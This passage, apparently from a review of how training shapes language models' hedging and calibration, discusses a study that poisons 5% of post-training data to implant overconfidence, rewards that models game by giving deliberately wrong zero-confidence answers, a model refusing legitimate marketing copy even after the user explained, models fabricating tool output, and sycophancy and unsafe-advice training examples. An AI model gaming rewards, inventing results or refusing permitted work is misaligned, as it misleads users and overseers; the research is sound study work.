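The wording of those mistakes probably comes from the training text as well. Obituaries state dates of birth without hedging, so a base model will tend to state guessed dates the same way. Telling a model to answer only if it knows doesn't necessarily help. When Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3, an open model, that instruction and asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates.

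Right-or-wrong grading does little to correct this. If the grader checks only the year, "It was 1961" and "I think it was 1961" both earn a point when the year is right and nothing when it is wrong. The reward encourages the model to name a year but doesn't favor either wording. A stricter grader that gave hedged answers no credit would push the model towards flat statements. Unless developers use a reward designed for calibration, preference training most likely determines the wording.

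### Learning from preferred answers

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, while discouraging the model from drifting too far from its starting point. In theory the result is

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

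Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the reward implied by the preferences, and β sets how strongly the method limits drift from the starting model.

Suppose a model answers "I think it was 1961" 60% of the time and "It was 1961" 40% of the time. If the unhedged answer's reward is higher by β, training multiplies its probability relative to the hedged answer by *e*, about 2.7, and its share rises from 40% to 64%. If the difference is three times β, its share rises to 93%. Because raters see only the text, a general preference for confident answers would produce the same shift whether the model was 95% or 55% sure of the year. Raters who checked the facts could do better by preferring the hedge when the date was wrong.

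It isn't clear that raters prefer hedged answers. The bilingual readers studied by Rathi and colleagues relied more on confident answers than on hedged ones, and raters may well react similarly. But choosing an answer to rely on is a different task from judging which of two answers is better written or more helpful.

### Altering 5% of the training data

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, directly tested whether a small amount of data can change how sure a model sounds. They started with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and Dolci, an open collection of post-training data, and altered about 5% of the data to show a chosen trait. One trait was overconfidence, defined as making sweeping, definitive claims without uncertainty.

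The researchers altered the data for both stages of post-training. For fine-tuning, they had a language model rewrite 87,000 responses to show the trait. For preference training, they had it write 13,680 new pairs in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. They needed both changes because preference training is poor at amplifying a behavior that a model rarely shows, unless the settings are so aggressive that they damage the model's other abilities.

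Bhalla and colleagues measured the result on everyday requests from AlpacaEval and on questions from OLMES, a suite that leans towards logic and mathematics. A language model judged whether each answer showed the trait. The altered data produced all five traits tested this way, including overconfidence, though often at different rates on the two sets. They plot the overconfidence rates as bars but don't give the percentages. The only rate they state is for a deliberately silly trait, working goblins into explanations, which appeared in half of the OLMES answers.

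For example, when asked how polar bears stay warm, the overconfident model wrote that they are "without question the most perfectly adapted mammals" for the cold and called their ability to stay warm "absolutely unparalleled". A version trained with one of the countermeasures gave a similar explanation, also starting with the thick fur, but without the superlatives.

The researchers tried four countermeasures during preference training:

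- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the training prompt that openly asks for overconfidence. The model can then attribute the tone to the instruction, which the researchers leave out when they test it.
- **Activation steering** pushes the model's internal activity towards the trait during training, so that its weights have less reason to change.
- **Token filtering** removes the words that a detector associates with the trait.
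- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the trait from the reward, so that sounding sure no longer earns anything extra.

Each of these substantially reduced the traits overall, but token filtering was less reliable. A tone of certainty spreads through a whole answer, so deleting particular words doesn't remove all of it. Filtering suits traits that depend on a few specific words, such as "goblin".

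Bhalla and colleagues also looked for each trait in the model's internal activity. For overconfidence, they took the difference between the average activity on overconfident answers and on neutral ones as a direction. On 200 new prompts, they could tell the two kinds of answer apart using this direction, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they steered the model along it, the answers scored 1.58 out of 2 on a combined measure of trait, relevance and fluency, the best result of six traits. Conflict avoidance, which includes piling up hedges to avoid taking a position, scored only 0.20. This model may be easier to steer toward sounding sure than toward sounding noncommittal. But many everyday requests don't call for a position, which would make conflict avoidance hard to show.

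The experiment provides much less evidence about excessive hedging. The paper includes a prompt for it, which asks for at least three hedging devices in nearly every sentence, and some sample answers, but it doesn't report how often excessive hedging occurred before or after the countermeasures. In one sample, the altered model was asked for a story in the style of Don DeLillo about immortal cats, and it introduced its draft as "tentative, arguably initial". This hedge can't have been about the chance of being wrong, because a story has no fact to be uncertain about.

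In another sample, a user asked for the source of a story that forged testimony from more than 200 doctors helped make marijuana illegal. The altered model suggested a 1944 report on cannabis, with qualifications. The version trained with reward shaping said that the case was "widely recognized" as *United States v. Dudley and Stephens*. Dudley and Stephens were in fact English sailors tried for murder after they killed and ate a cabin boy. Reward shaping had removed most of the hedging, but the confident answer was worse than the hedged one. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate tone, but it shows why less hedging is not evidence of better answers.

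The experiment shows that fairly little data can change a model's tone, but it didn't measure whether the tone matched the model's confidence. The two answers in each preference pair also differed mainly in the trait, whereas in ordinary data a preference for confident wording would be mixed up with preferences about accuracy, length and formatting.

Ordinary data can teach a model a manner that it uses on one subject, though. In the unaltered Dolci data, Bhalla and colleagues found preference pairs that rewarded going along with a user's speculative ideas about physics. Preference training made the model do this more often on physics prompts but only slightly changed its scores on general tests of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Groups of prompts like this one often made up only about 0.1% of the data, so a developer who looked only at averages would probably miss them.

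### What developers ask for

Some developers also write down how they want a model to handle uncertainty. Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution, which it uses at several stages of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered to a limited group of partners in April, explains how the company tests whether models follow the constitution. The honesty test measures whether a model is truthful, calibrated and free of "epistemic cowardice", which roughly means being vague to avoid controversy. Another test measures whether the model treats caution as having downsides. Together, these tests favour conditional hedging and count both bluffing and needless caution as failures.

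The results suggest that it is hard for a model to avoid being either too cautious or too quick to give in. In about 1,000 simulated conversations, Mythos Preview did at least as well as earlier Claude models on all 15 measures. Anthropic read its lowest-scoring conversations and found that too much caution was the more common problem. For example, the model refused to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product, and usually kept refusing after the user explained. In others, it gave in too easily and began to doubt that its stated values were its own when pressed to be "maximally honest". Another Claude model graded the conversations, so it may have shared some of Mythos Preview's blind spots.

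Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on three sets of obscure factual questions, one of them AA-Omniscience, without letting it search the web. It had the highest net score, meaning right answers minus wrong ones, of the Claude models compared. Anthropic takes this to indicate better calibration, but a model can also raise its net score simply by knowing more. Here are three imaginary models on 100 questions:

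| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Knows more, still always guesses | 75 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Knows the same, abstains when unsure | 60 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The last two have the same net score, although only one has learned to abstain when it lacks the answer. A reader needs separate counts of wrong answers and abstentions to tell them apart. More knowledge helps users, but it isn't an improvement in calibration.

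Two of Anthropic's other tests are more informative about false claims. In one, Anthropic asked models about made-up concepts and theories, first directly ("Does X exist?") and then in a way that assumed they were real ("How is X typically applied?"). A model failed if it said X didn't exist when asked directly but answered the indirect question as if it did. Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the Claude models. In the other test, Mythos Preview received 500 requests that needed a tool it didn't have and 500 that referred to missing material, such as an attachment. It invented results less often than earlier models, which frequently wrote fake output as if they had run a command. The comparison is unfair to Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had selected prompts on which that model tended to fail.

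These results concern abstention and invented facts, and a model can do well on both while misjudging the value of its own ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.2, a newer model released in November. After teams of experts used it in a biology research exercise, Anthropic concluded that it was very capable at reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It tended to treat minor variations on existing work as more original than they were. A test of obscure facts can't detect this error, which is also harder to grade because experts have to read the proposals.

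### A model that hedged about itself

Mythos Preview hedged most conspicuously when asked about itself. Anthropic had another Claude model interview it about 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory, around 50 times each. In every interview, Mythos Preview said it was highly uncertain whether it was a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. In 83% of them, it also said its reports about itself might be unreliable because they came from its training. Its final summaries were often very long and consisted mostly of qualifications.

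Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, found much the same thing in 259 interviews with two earlier versions of the model. The model readily talked as if it had experiences, but usually qualified this by describing "something that functions like" a feeling. When interviewers pressed it on whether it was conscious, it usually gave a qualified yes. It also consistently named hedging less as one of three changes it would like to see in itself.

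To find the cause, Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. For these hedges, the method often picked out data about the model's character, specifically about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. This didn't surprise Anthropic, because the constitution describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. The hedges also varied in wording and traced back to several kinds of data, so the model wasn't only repeating a memorised script.

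This is good evidence about where the hedging comes from, but not proof. Influence functions only give estimates, and finding related training data doesn't show that the hedging would disappear without it. A stronger test would be to train a version of the model without that data and repeat the interviews.

Anthropic considered some of the model's hedging appropriate, because the model probably can't inspect its own internal states reliably. But it called the model's attraction to the topic excessive and, in some cases, "overly performative", and said it would like to avoid directly training the model to make such assertions.

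*Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, published soon after the system card, questions whether the hedging was sincere. The essay contrasts two ways a model could come to express uncertainty. Training might simply reward uncertain answers and penalise confident ones. Or the model might learn Anthropic's reasons for being uncertain, have a chance to disagree without penalty, and arrive at the same view. The essay argues that only the second would make the uncertainty part of what the model believes, and that Anthropic's constitution seems to promise this when it invites Claude to question and challenge the document.

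The essay's main evidence that the uncertainty was a training target comes from Anthropic. Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare there, said in an interview that the aim was for Claude's responses to match the company's own uncertainty, and that such answers are "overwhelmingly shaped" by training decisions. The essay also treats Anthropic's wish to avoid directly training these assertions as a hint that it had trained them directly. But its quotation from the system card omits the remark that hedging seems appropriate in these circumstances, which makes Anthropic sound more critical of the model than it was.

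Fish's comments make it fairly clear that Anthropic deliberately shaped the model's uncertainty about consciousness. The hedging could still be sincere, since people also learn from others when to say they don't know, and a trained hedge can match what a model has reason to believe. The usual tests can't settle whether it is sincere. Measuring calibration requires known correct answers, and there are none for machine consciousness. Resampling doesn't help either, because a model that says "I don't know" 20 times out of 20 would appear confident in that answer, however it had learned to give it.

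The essay reports several models' answers to the question "Do you think you are conscious?" Claude Opus 4.5 said it didn't know, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro said they didn't think they were. The companies that built these models presumably have similar evidence about machine consciousness, so the difference more likely reflects what each company trained its model to say. A reader therefore shouldn't treat Claude's hedge, or the others' lack of one, as independent evidence about whether these models are conscious.

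The case also suggests that hedging can depend strongly on the subject. Mythos Preview hedged heavily in conversations about its inner life, but its hedging rate there would be a poor guide to its answers about history or chemistry. However, Anthropic didn't report comparable rates for other subjects, and the essay mentions the same pattern in unrelated conversations without counting them. Narrow training can also reduce commitment in other fields, as with a model that stopped committing to answers after further training on legal text. For Mythos Preview, the influence estimates at least point to data about the model's inner life, the same subject on which it hedged heavily.

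## Training a model to hedge when it is unsure

To make a model hedge only when it is unsure, developers need an estimate of its confidence in each answer and a way to match its wording to that estimate. Researchers have tried fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and rewriting answers afterwards. In a made-up example that helps to compare these methods, a model is asked ten times when a town museum opened, and it answers 1961 six times, 1959 three times and 1964 once.

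### Hedges that match the model's own agreement

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduces a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, or FUT. It needs only a model and a list of questions, with no answer key. The researchers prepare the training examples in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. For each answer, work out what share of the other nine don't contradict it, and take that share as the model's confidence.
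3. Look up a matching hedge in a list that runs from "impossible" (up to 10%) through "possible" (40% to 55%) to "certain" (over 90%). The list draws on studies of how people read these words.
4. Add the hedge, either by having another language model work it into the sentence or by appending a short phrase such as "It is likely."

They then fine-tune the original model on its own hedged answers.

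In the museum example, each "1961" matches five of the other nine answers, which gives a confidence of 0.56, so the six "1961" answers become "It is likely that the museum opened in 1961". Each "1959" matches two of the other nine and gets "unlikely". The single "1964" matches none and gets "impossible". All ten answers go into the training data, so the model should keep giving each date about as often as before, but with a hedge attached.

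The researchers trained three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 5,654 questions from PopQA, a difficult set of factual questions. They tested the largest, OLMo2 13B, on PopQA and on two other sets it had not trained on. Faithfulness here means the cMFG score, which weights every level of confidence equally.

| OLMo2 13B | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
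| Faithfulness, told to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Faithfulness after FUT | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, ordinary prompt | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy after FUT | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |

Almost all of the gain carried over to the other two sets, though accuracy fell by up to 3.3 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't a strict out-of-domain test, because all three sets consist of short factual questions. The results varied by model. Tülu3 8B reached only 0.71, and when the researchers appended its hedges instead of working them into the sentence, it did no better than the untrained model did when told to express uncertainty.

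A faithfulness score of 0.78 is above the range that Yona and colleagues give for the best current models, but only slightly above the 0.75 that a model would score by hedging every claim at 50%. The variation in the trained model's wording is more useful evidence. On PopQA it called 34% of its answers "impossible" and 2% "certain", with the rest in between. Assigning that same mix of hedges at random would score only about 0.63, so the hedges follow the model's confidence to a fair extent.

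Some answers are oddly worded, though, such as "It is almost impossible that the director of Anything Else is the Hartman Genus", which most readers would take as a denial. More than half of the PopQA answers were "impossible" or "almost impossible", and for many of these, abstaining would probably have been clearer. The method doesn't depend on these particular words, since faithfulness was 0.80 with a different list, from "highly improbable" to "definite".

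FUT's main limitation is that it can't correct misplaced confidence. Suppose another museum opened in 1912, but the model answers 1902 ten times out of ten. FUT would train it to say "It is certain that the museum opened in 1902". The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't stop models from being "confidently wrong", and they leave correctness to the model's earlier training. That is reasonable, but "It is certain" arguably leaves a reader worse off than the flat statement the model would have given before.

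A more recent method handles confidence and wording in separate steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* criticises FUT's sentence templates as repetitive and likely to limit generalization. Its method first uses reinforcement learning to train a model to put a faithful confidence score after each sentence. A second model then turns the scores into hedges that suit the reader and the context. Separating the steps also avoids the repetition that can come from rewarding hedges directly, since reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few phrases and the usual faithfulness scores don't penalise this.

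During training, the model also predicts how faithful its scores are. Answers with above-average faithfulness get extra weight if this prediction was accurate. This improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. The researchers trained on one dataset and report gains across ten tasks. Unlike FUT, this method needs an answer key, because its reward also includes accuracy and calibration.

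### Correcting confidence with known answers

If a model's answers agree with one another more often than they are right, hedges based on agreement will sound too sure. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) correct for this using questions with known answers, ideally questions the model hasn't seen in training. They sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, group the answers that mean the same thing, and check how often answers at each level of agreement are right. They then use isotonic regression to fit a curve that converts agreement into a probability of being right. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls when agreement rises.

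If answers with 60% agreement are right 45% of the time, the curve converts 0.60 to 0.45, and the museum answer becomes "1961 (medium confidence)". The researchers use five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and fine-tune the model on its own labelled answers. The fine-tuned model then produces an answer and a label together, without repeated sampling.

They tested two small models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and on SocialIQA, which has questions about social situations. In the table, the first figure is for the confidence the untrained model states when asked, and the second is for the trained model's labels.

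| Model and test | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of the most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.59 → 0.69 | 63.7% → 60.1% | 64.3% → 76.6% |
| Llama-3B, MMLU | 0.55 → 0.74 | 61.3% → 53.2% | 64.7% → 75.9% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.54 → 0.63 | 72.1% → 71.2% | 73.8% → 80.0% |
| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.55 → 0.78 | 68.5% → 65.3% | 71.2% → 83.3% |

The labels became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In all four cases, their AUROC was also higher than that of a method that samples 20 answers every time someone asks a question. Llama-3B's accuracy on MMLU fell by eight points, which is a large drop, though Hager and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small.

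Part of the loss may come from a trade-off in choosing the training examples. The model needs to see wrong answers labelled "very low confidence", or it may rarely learn to use that label. But training it on wrong answers can teach it to give them. The researchers limit the number of wrong answers and treat that limit as a setting to adjust.

The curve can't add information that agreement lacks. Because it never falls as agreement rises, it can change how confident the model sounds but can't rank a less consistent answer above a more consistent one. If agreement were unrelated to accuracy, the best curve would be a flat line at the average accuracy, and every answer would get the same label, as with the imaginary Model A, which gave 70% to everything. The correction also works only on average. If fully consistent answers are right 85% of the time, the wrong "1902" still gets "very high confidence".

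Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, had earlier built a similar method for Google's Gemini 1.0 models. They asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence, instead of counting agreement. They capped the number of examples at each confidence level so that no single hedge dominated the training data. The resulting hedges were well calibrated on new questions from the same two datasets. The researchers left out a third dataset, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, because the model's confidence in its answers there was too poorly calibrated, even after correction.

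They also found that hedges were best calibrated when they came after the answer. This makes sense because the model writes one token at a time, and by then it has an answer to assess. But the FUT study found that hedges within the sentence, which often came before the answer, were more faithful than those added at the end. The two studies used different models and measures, so the best position for a hedge is still unclear.

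### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for stating the right confidence, without anyone writing examples. The Brier score suits this because its expected penalty, (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), is smallest when the stated confidence *q* equals the true chance *p* of being right. In the museum example, suppose "1961" has a 60% chance of being right. The expected penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.33 if it states 90%.

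This reward has a serious flaw if used alone. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by giving answers that are certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on this reward alone. It learned to do this, and its accuracy was at most 0.03% on every dataset.

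Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding one point for a right answer:

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{right}} - (q - \mathbb{1}_{\text{right}})^2$$

where the symbol 𝟙 equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When *q* equals *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since this rises with *p*, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. The balance between the two parts is important. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half.

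| Chance that the best answer is right | Brier penalty alone | One point plus Brier | One point plus double Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, stated confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wherever a figure is below zero, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward. Tan and colleagues tested the double penalty on questions from which they had removed some of the evidence. Accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under a reward for correctness alone. The model seemed to be giving up on the questions it was least likely to get right. On one set of mathematics problems accuracy barely changed, so the flaw doesn't always have much effect in practice.

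Some of the models that exploited such rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The study counts this as a wrong answer, but a reader might see it as a sensible abstention. With the double penalty, a model does best to give up when its chance of being right is below 50%, the same threshold as on a test that deducts one point for a mistake. Inventing an answer it expected to be wrong would be much worse.

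Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence score. They then tested the model on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

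| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on the other six | ECE on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone made calibration on the other datasets slightly worse than in the base model. Adding the Brier term cut the calibration error on those datasets by more than half, to 0.21, which was still seven times the error on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on datasets outside training is often high in absolute terms. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers to the same question that couldn't all be right.

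Discrimination declined much less than calibration. The AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and averaged 0.68 on the other six, against 0.50 in both cases for the model rewarded only for correctness. On unfamiliar questions, the stated confidence was about as good at separating right answers from wrong ones as it was on HotpotQA, but much less accurate about how likely each answer was to be right.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty, its HotpotQA error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

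Calibration learned on one kind of question may not transfer to another. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training with a Brier reward cut the calibration error from 42% to 16% on the kinds of trivia questions used in training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error rose slightly, from 32% to 33%. With a different reward, which gave the model confidence targets based on how widely its sampled answers varied, the error was 7% on the trivia questions and 3% on GSM8K. Honest confidence earns the best Brier reward on the training questions, but that doesn't determine what a model will do on other questions, where it gets no reward.

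Researchers are still adjusting these rewards. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the correctness point and the Brier penalty but also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. A model still does best by stating the true probability, but when its stated confidence is off, it tends to err in the direction that is punished less. This could be useful in medicine or law, where a developer may prefer a slightly overcautious model.

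### Rewriting the answer

The Brier reward produces numbers that still have to be turned into hedges. One alternative is to leave out the hedge and make the claim weaker. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) again starts with sampled answers, 100 for each question. It groups answers with the same meaning, takes the most common one, and adds the others in order of similarity. At each stage, a language model writes a claim that covers the answers added so far and excludes the rest. For the museum, the first claim might be "It opened in 1961", the next "It opened between 1959 and 1961" and the last "It opened between 1959 and 1964".

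Questions with known answers then determine how far to go. If λ is the share of sampled answers that a claim must cover, and *R*(λ) is the resulting error rate, the researchers use statistical tests to choose a λ for which

$$P\big(R(\lambda) \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here ε is the highest acceptable error rate and α is the accepted risk of exceeding it. This guarantee is much stronger than any hedge, but it applies to the average over questions like those in the calibration set, so a reader can't rely on it for one particular answer or in a new subject.

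In one example, an 8-billion-parameter model said that the performer Pepi Litman was born in Kiev, which was wrong. "A major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right. By giving vaguer answers like this, the small model got a higher factuality score than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The higher score doesn't mean that the small model had more factual knowledge, because the scoring accepted vague answers as long as they were consistent with the truth.

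The method can easily make answers too vague. A model that leans towards Los Angeles when asked for the largest city in the United States might say "a coastal city", which is safe but barely answers the question. Jiang and colleagues found that claims became steadily less informative as they covered more of the sampled answers. Still, the method did much better than abstention on SimpleQA, because the model was rarely sure enough to give a specific answer.

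Sampling 100 answers and rewriting them repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also fine-tuned a model on 3,770 finished examples to do the rewriting directly. They tested it on claims from biographies, a different kind of text. As they raised the required confidence from "guess" to "certain", its claims became vaguer and more often true. A model without this fine-tuning didn't consistently follow similar instructions.

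Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, keep the claim and change the hedge. They take an answer from a model and estimate its confidence μ from the wording, the token probabilities or the agreement among 20 samples. They then correct it with a simpler curve than the one in Uncertainty Distillation:

$$\mu' = \sigma\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\big)$$

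The logit function maps probabilities onto an unlimited scale, and σ converts the result back to a probability. The researchers use an answer key to fit *w*, which enlarges or shrinks differences in confidence, and *b*, which shifts all the estimates up or down. Software then looks up hedges that convey roughly the corrected confidence, and another language model adds them to the answer. The museum answer might become "It may well have opened in 1961". The original model's weights don't change, so a developer can replace the curve or the list of hedges without retraining it.

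With agreement as the starting signal, the fitted curve reduced calibration error by 45% to 59% on average when it came from the same dataset as the test questions, and by 30% to 62% when it came from another dataset. A curve fitted on TruthfulQA even worked better on MMLU than MMLU's own curve. Yeh and colleagues explain that fitting on a dataset with a stronger bias produces a stronger correction, which helps on other datasets if the errors there are in the same direction. When models are overconfident everywhere, a general reduction in confidence will look like successful transfer, but it would do harm in a subject where the model was already too cautious.

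Three small language models, not people, rated how sure the rewritten answers sounded. The same models rated the hedges for the lookup list, and all three were among the five models whose answers the researchers were trying to improve. The researchers checked the raters against human judgments on a separate benchmark, but testing the rewritten answers on human readers would be more convincing.

### Examples that only sound cautious

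Fine-tuning a model on a collection of cautious-sounding answers would be much easier than FUT, but the hedges might not match the model's confidence. For example, a writer told to sound careful might produce both "I think the museum opened in 1961" and "I think the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", even though the model gives the 1889 date ten times out of ten. FUT would have used "likely" for the museum and "certain" for the tower.

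Fine-tuning will faithfully copy this pattern. Suppose a share *h* of the training answers to a certain kind of question contain a hedge, and the model hedges with probability *s*. The average training loss for that choice is

$$-h\log s - (1-h)\log(1-s)$$

which is smallest when *s* equals *h*. If the writer hedges 80% of the time whatever the question, the model does best by hedging 80% of the time on everything, including the Eiffel Tower. The FUT examples have a different *h* for each level of agreement, so the model can reduce its loss only by picking up on something that predicts its own agreement. The loss function is the same in both cases, and only the data differ.

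Careful writers hedge according to what they know, which may differ from what the model knows. A local historian would write "The museum opened in 1961" with no hedge, and training on that sentence would teach the model to state the date flatly even if it gives that date only 60% of the time when asked. Chaudhry and colleagues warn that hedges that don't match the model's knowledge can later lead to "hallucinated expressions" of uncertainty. They also mention earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who set confidence targets according to a model's average performance on each type of mathematics problem. These targets tie hedging to real accuracy, but a model could meet them by recognising the type of problem, without assessing its own answer.

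Copying hedges from existing models isn't much better. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones when nobody asked them to. A hedge was therefore only a weak sign that an answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.56.

A model can also learn to imitate caution by accident. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models that answer questions about images. They reworded 96 answers without changing the underlying claims, replacing phrases such as "there is" with "there appears to be" and adding openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". All three AI judges scored the new versions higher and flagged slightly fewer of them as containing invented details.

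In a set of preference data labelled by AI judges, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After preference training on these pairs, one model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before, and "seems to be" appeared about four times as often. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the judges' taste in wording rather than how to look at the image more carefully. They didn't measure whether the added hedges followed the model's confidence, so the results show that hedging increased but not whether it increased uniformly. Human readers in earlier experiments, by contrast, relied more on confident wording. A developer who switches from human raters to AI judges could therefore change how much a model hedges without meaning to.

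Imitation does have one odd advantage over the better methods, which shows up with the museum that opened in 1912 but that the model always dates to 1902:

| Method | Effect on a wrong answer that the model gives every time |
|---|---|
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Trains the model to call it certain |
| Uncertainty Distillation | Gives it the average confidence that fully consistent answers deserve |
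| Correctness and Brier reward | Can lower its confidence if the question or reasoning contains signs of trouble |
| Conformal Linguistic Calibration | Leaves it unchanged, because the samples offer no alternative |
| Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration, using agreement | Adds the hedge that suits fully consistent answers on average |
| Cautious-sounding examples | Hedges it, along with nearly everything else |

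A model is certain to hedge this mistake only if it hedges everything, which would make its hedges useless to the reader. Of the other methods, the Brier reward has the best chance of catching the mistake, because the model can learn to use any clue that predicts its errors, not just disagreement among its answers.

Before training, developers can check whether their examples would teach the model to hedge when it is unsure or only to imitate caution. They can sample several answers from the model to each training question and see whether the examples hedge more on questions where those answers disagree. If they don't, the training data contains no link between the model's uncertainty and hedging for it to learn.

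## How a trained manner spreads from one subject to others

Fine-tuning examples usually cover far fewer subjects than users ask about, so a developer who wants a model to hedge has to rely on the habit spreading to the rest. No published study seems to have trained a model to hedge in one subject and then counted its hedges in unrelated ones. Most of the evidence on how far a manner spreads comes from studies of other traits, such as flattering users, giving dangerous advice and confidently making things up.

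Suppose a model is trained on 2,000 medical examples that all contain a hedge. It could reach the same training loss by hedging only on medical questions or by hedging on everything, because the data contains no other subjects. It learns whichever behavior requires the easier change to its weights. If the model already has some internal activity that makes its wording tentative on any subject, strengthening that activity lowers the loss on all 2,000 examples at once. To hedge only on medicine, the model would also have to check the subject, which would not lower the loss any further. This is partly speculation, but it would explain why narrow training so often has broad effects.

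### A straight line between subjects

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how well a trait's rate in the training subject predicts its rate in other subjects. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3, OLMo 3, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture from the rest.

Some models learned to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. In one training example, the advice to a new skateboarder is to start with stair sets and skip the protective gear. Other models learned sycophancy about law or medicine. In a legal example, a user believes a company should answer a cease-and-desist letter by sending the competitor all its confidential information, and the model replies that the user is absolutely right.

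The researchers varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, producing models that showed the trait rarely, often or nearly always. They then asked each model about the training subject and several other subjects, and used another language model to identify which answers showed the trait.

Rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a plot of one rate against another tends to bend near the ends. The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, stretches those ends out. It converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. After this conversion, the rates roughly followed a straight line:

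$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$p_{\text{trained}}$ is the trait's rate in the training subject, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is its rate in another subject. The slope β sets how quickly $p_{\text{other}}$ rises with $p_{\text{trained}}$, and the intercept α shifts the line up or down.

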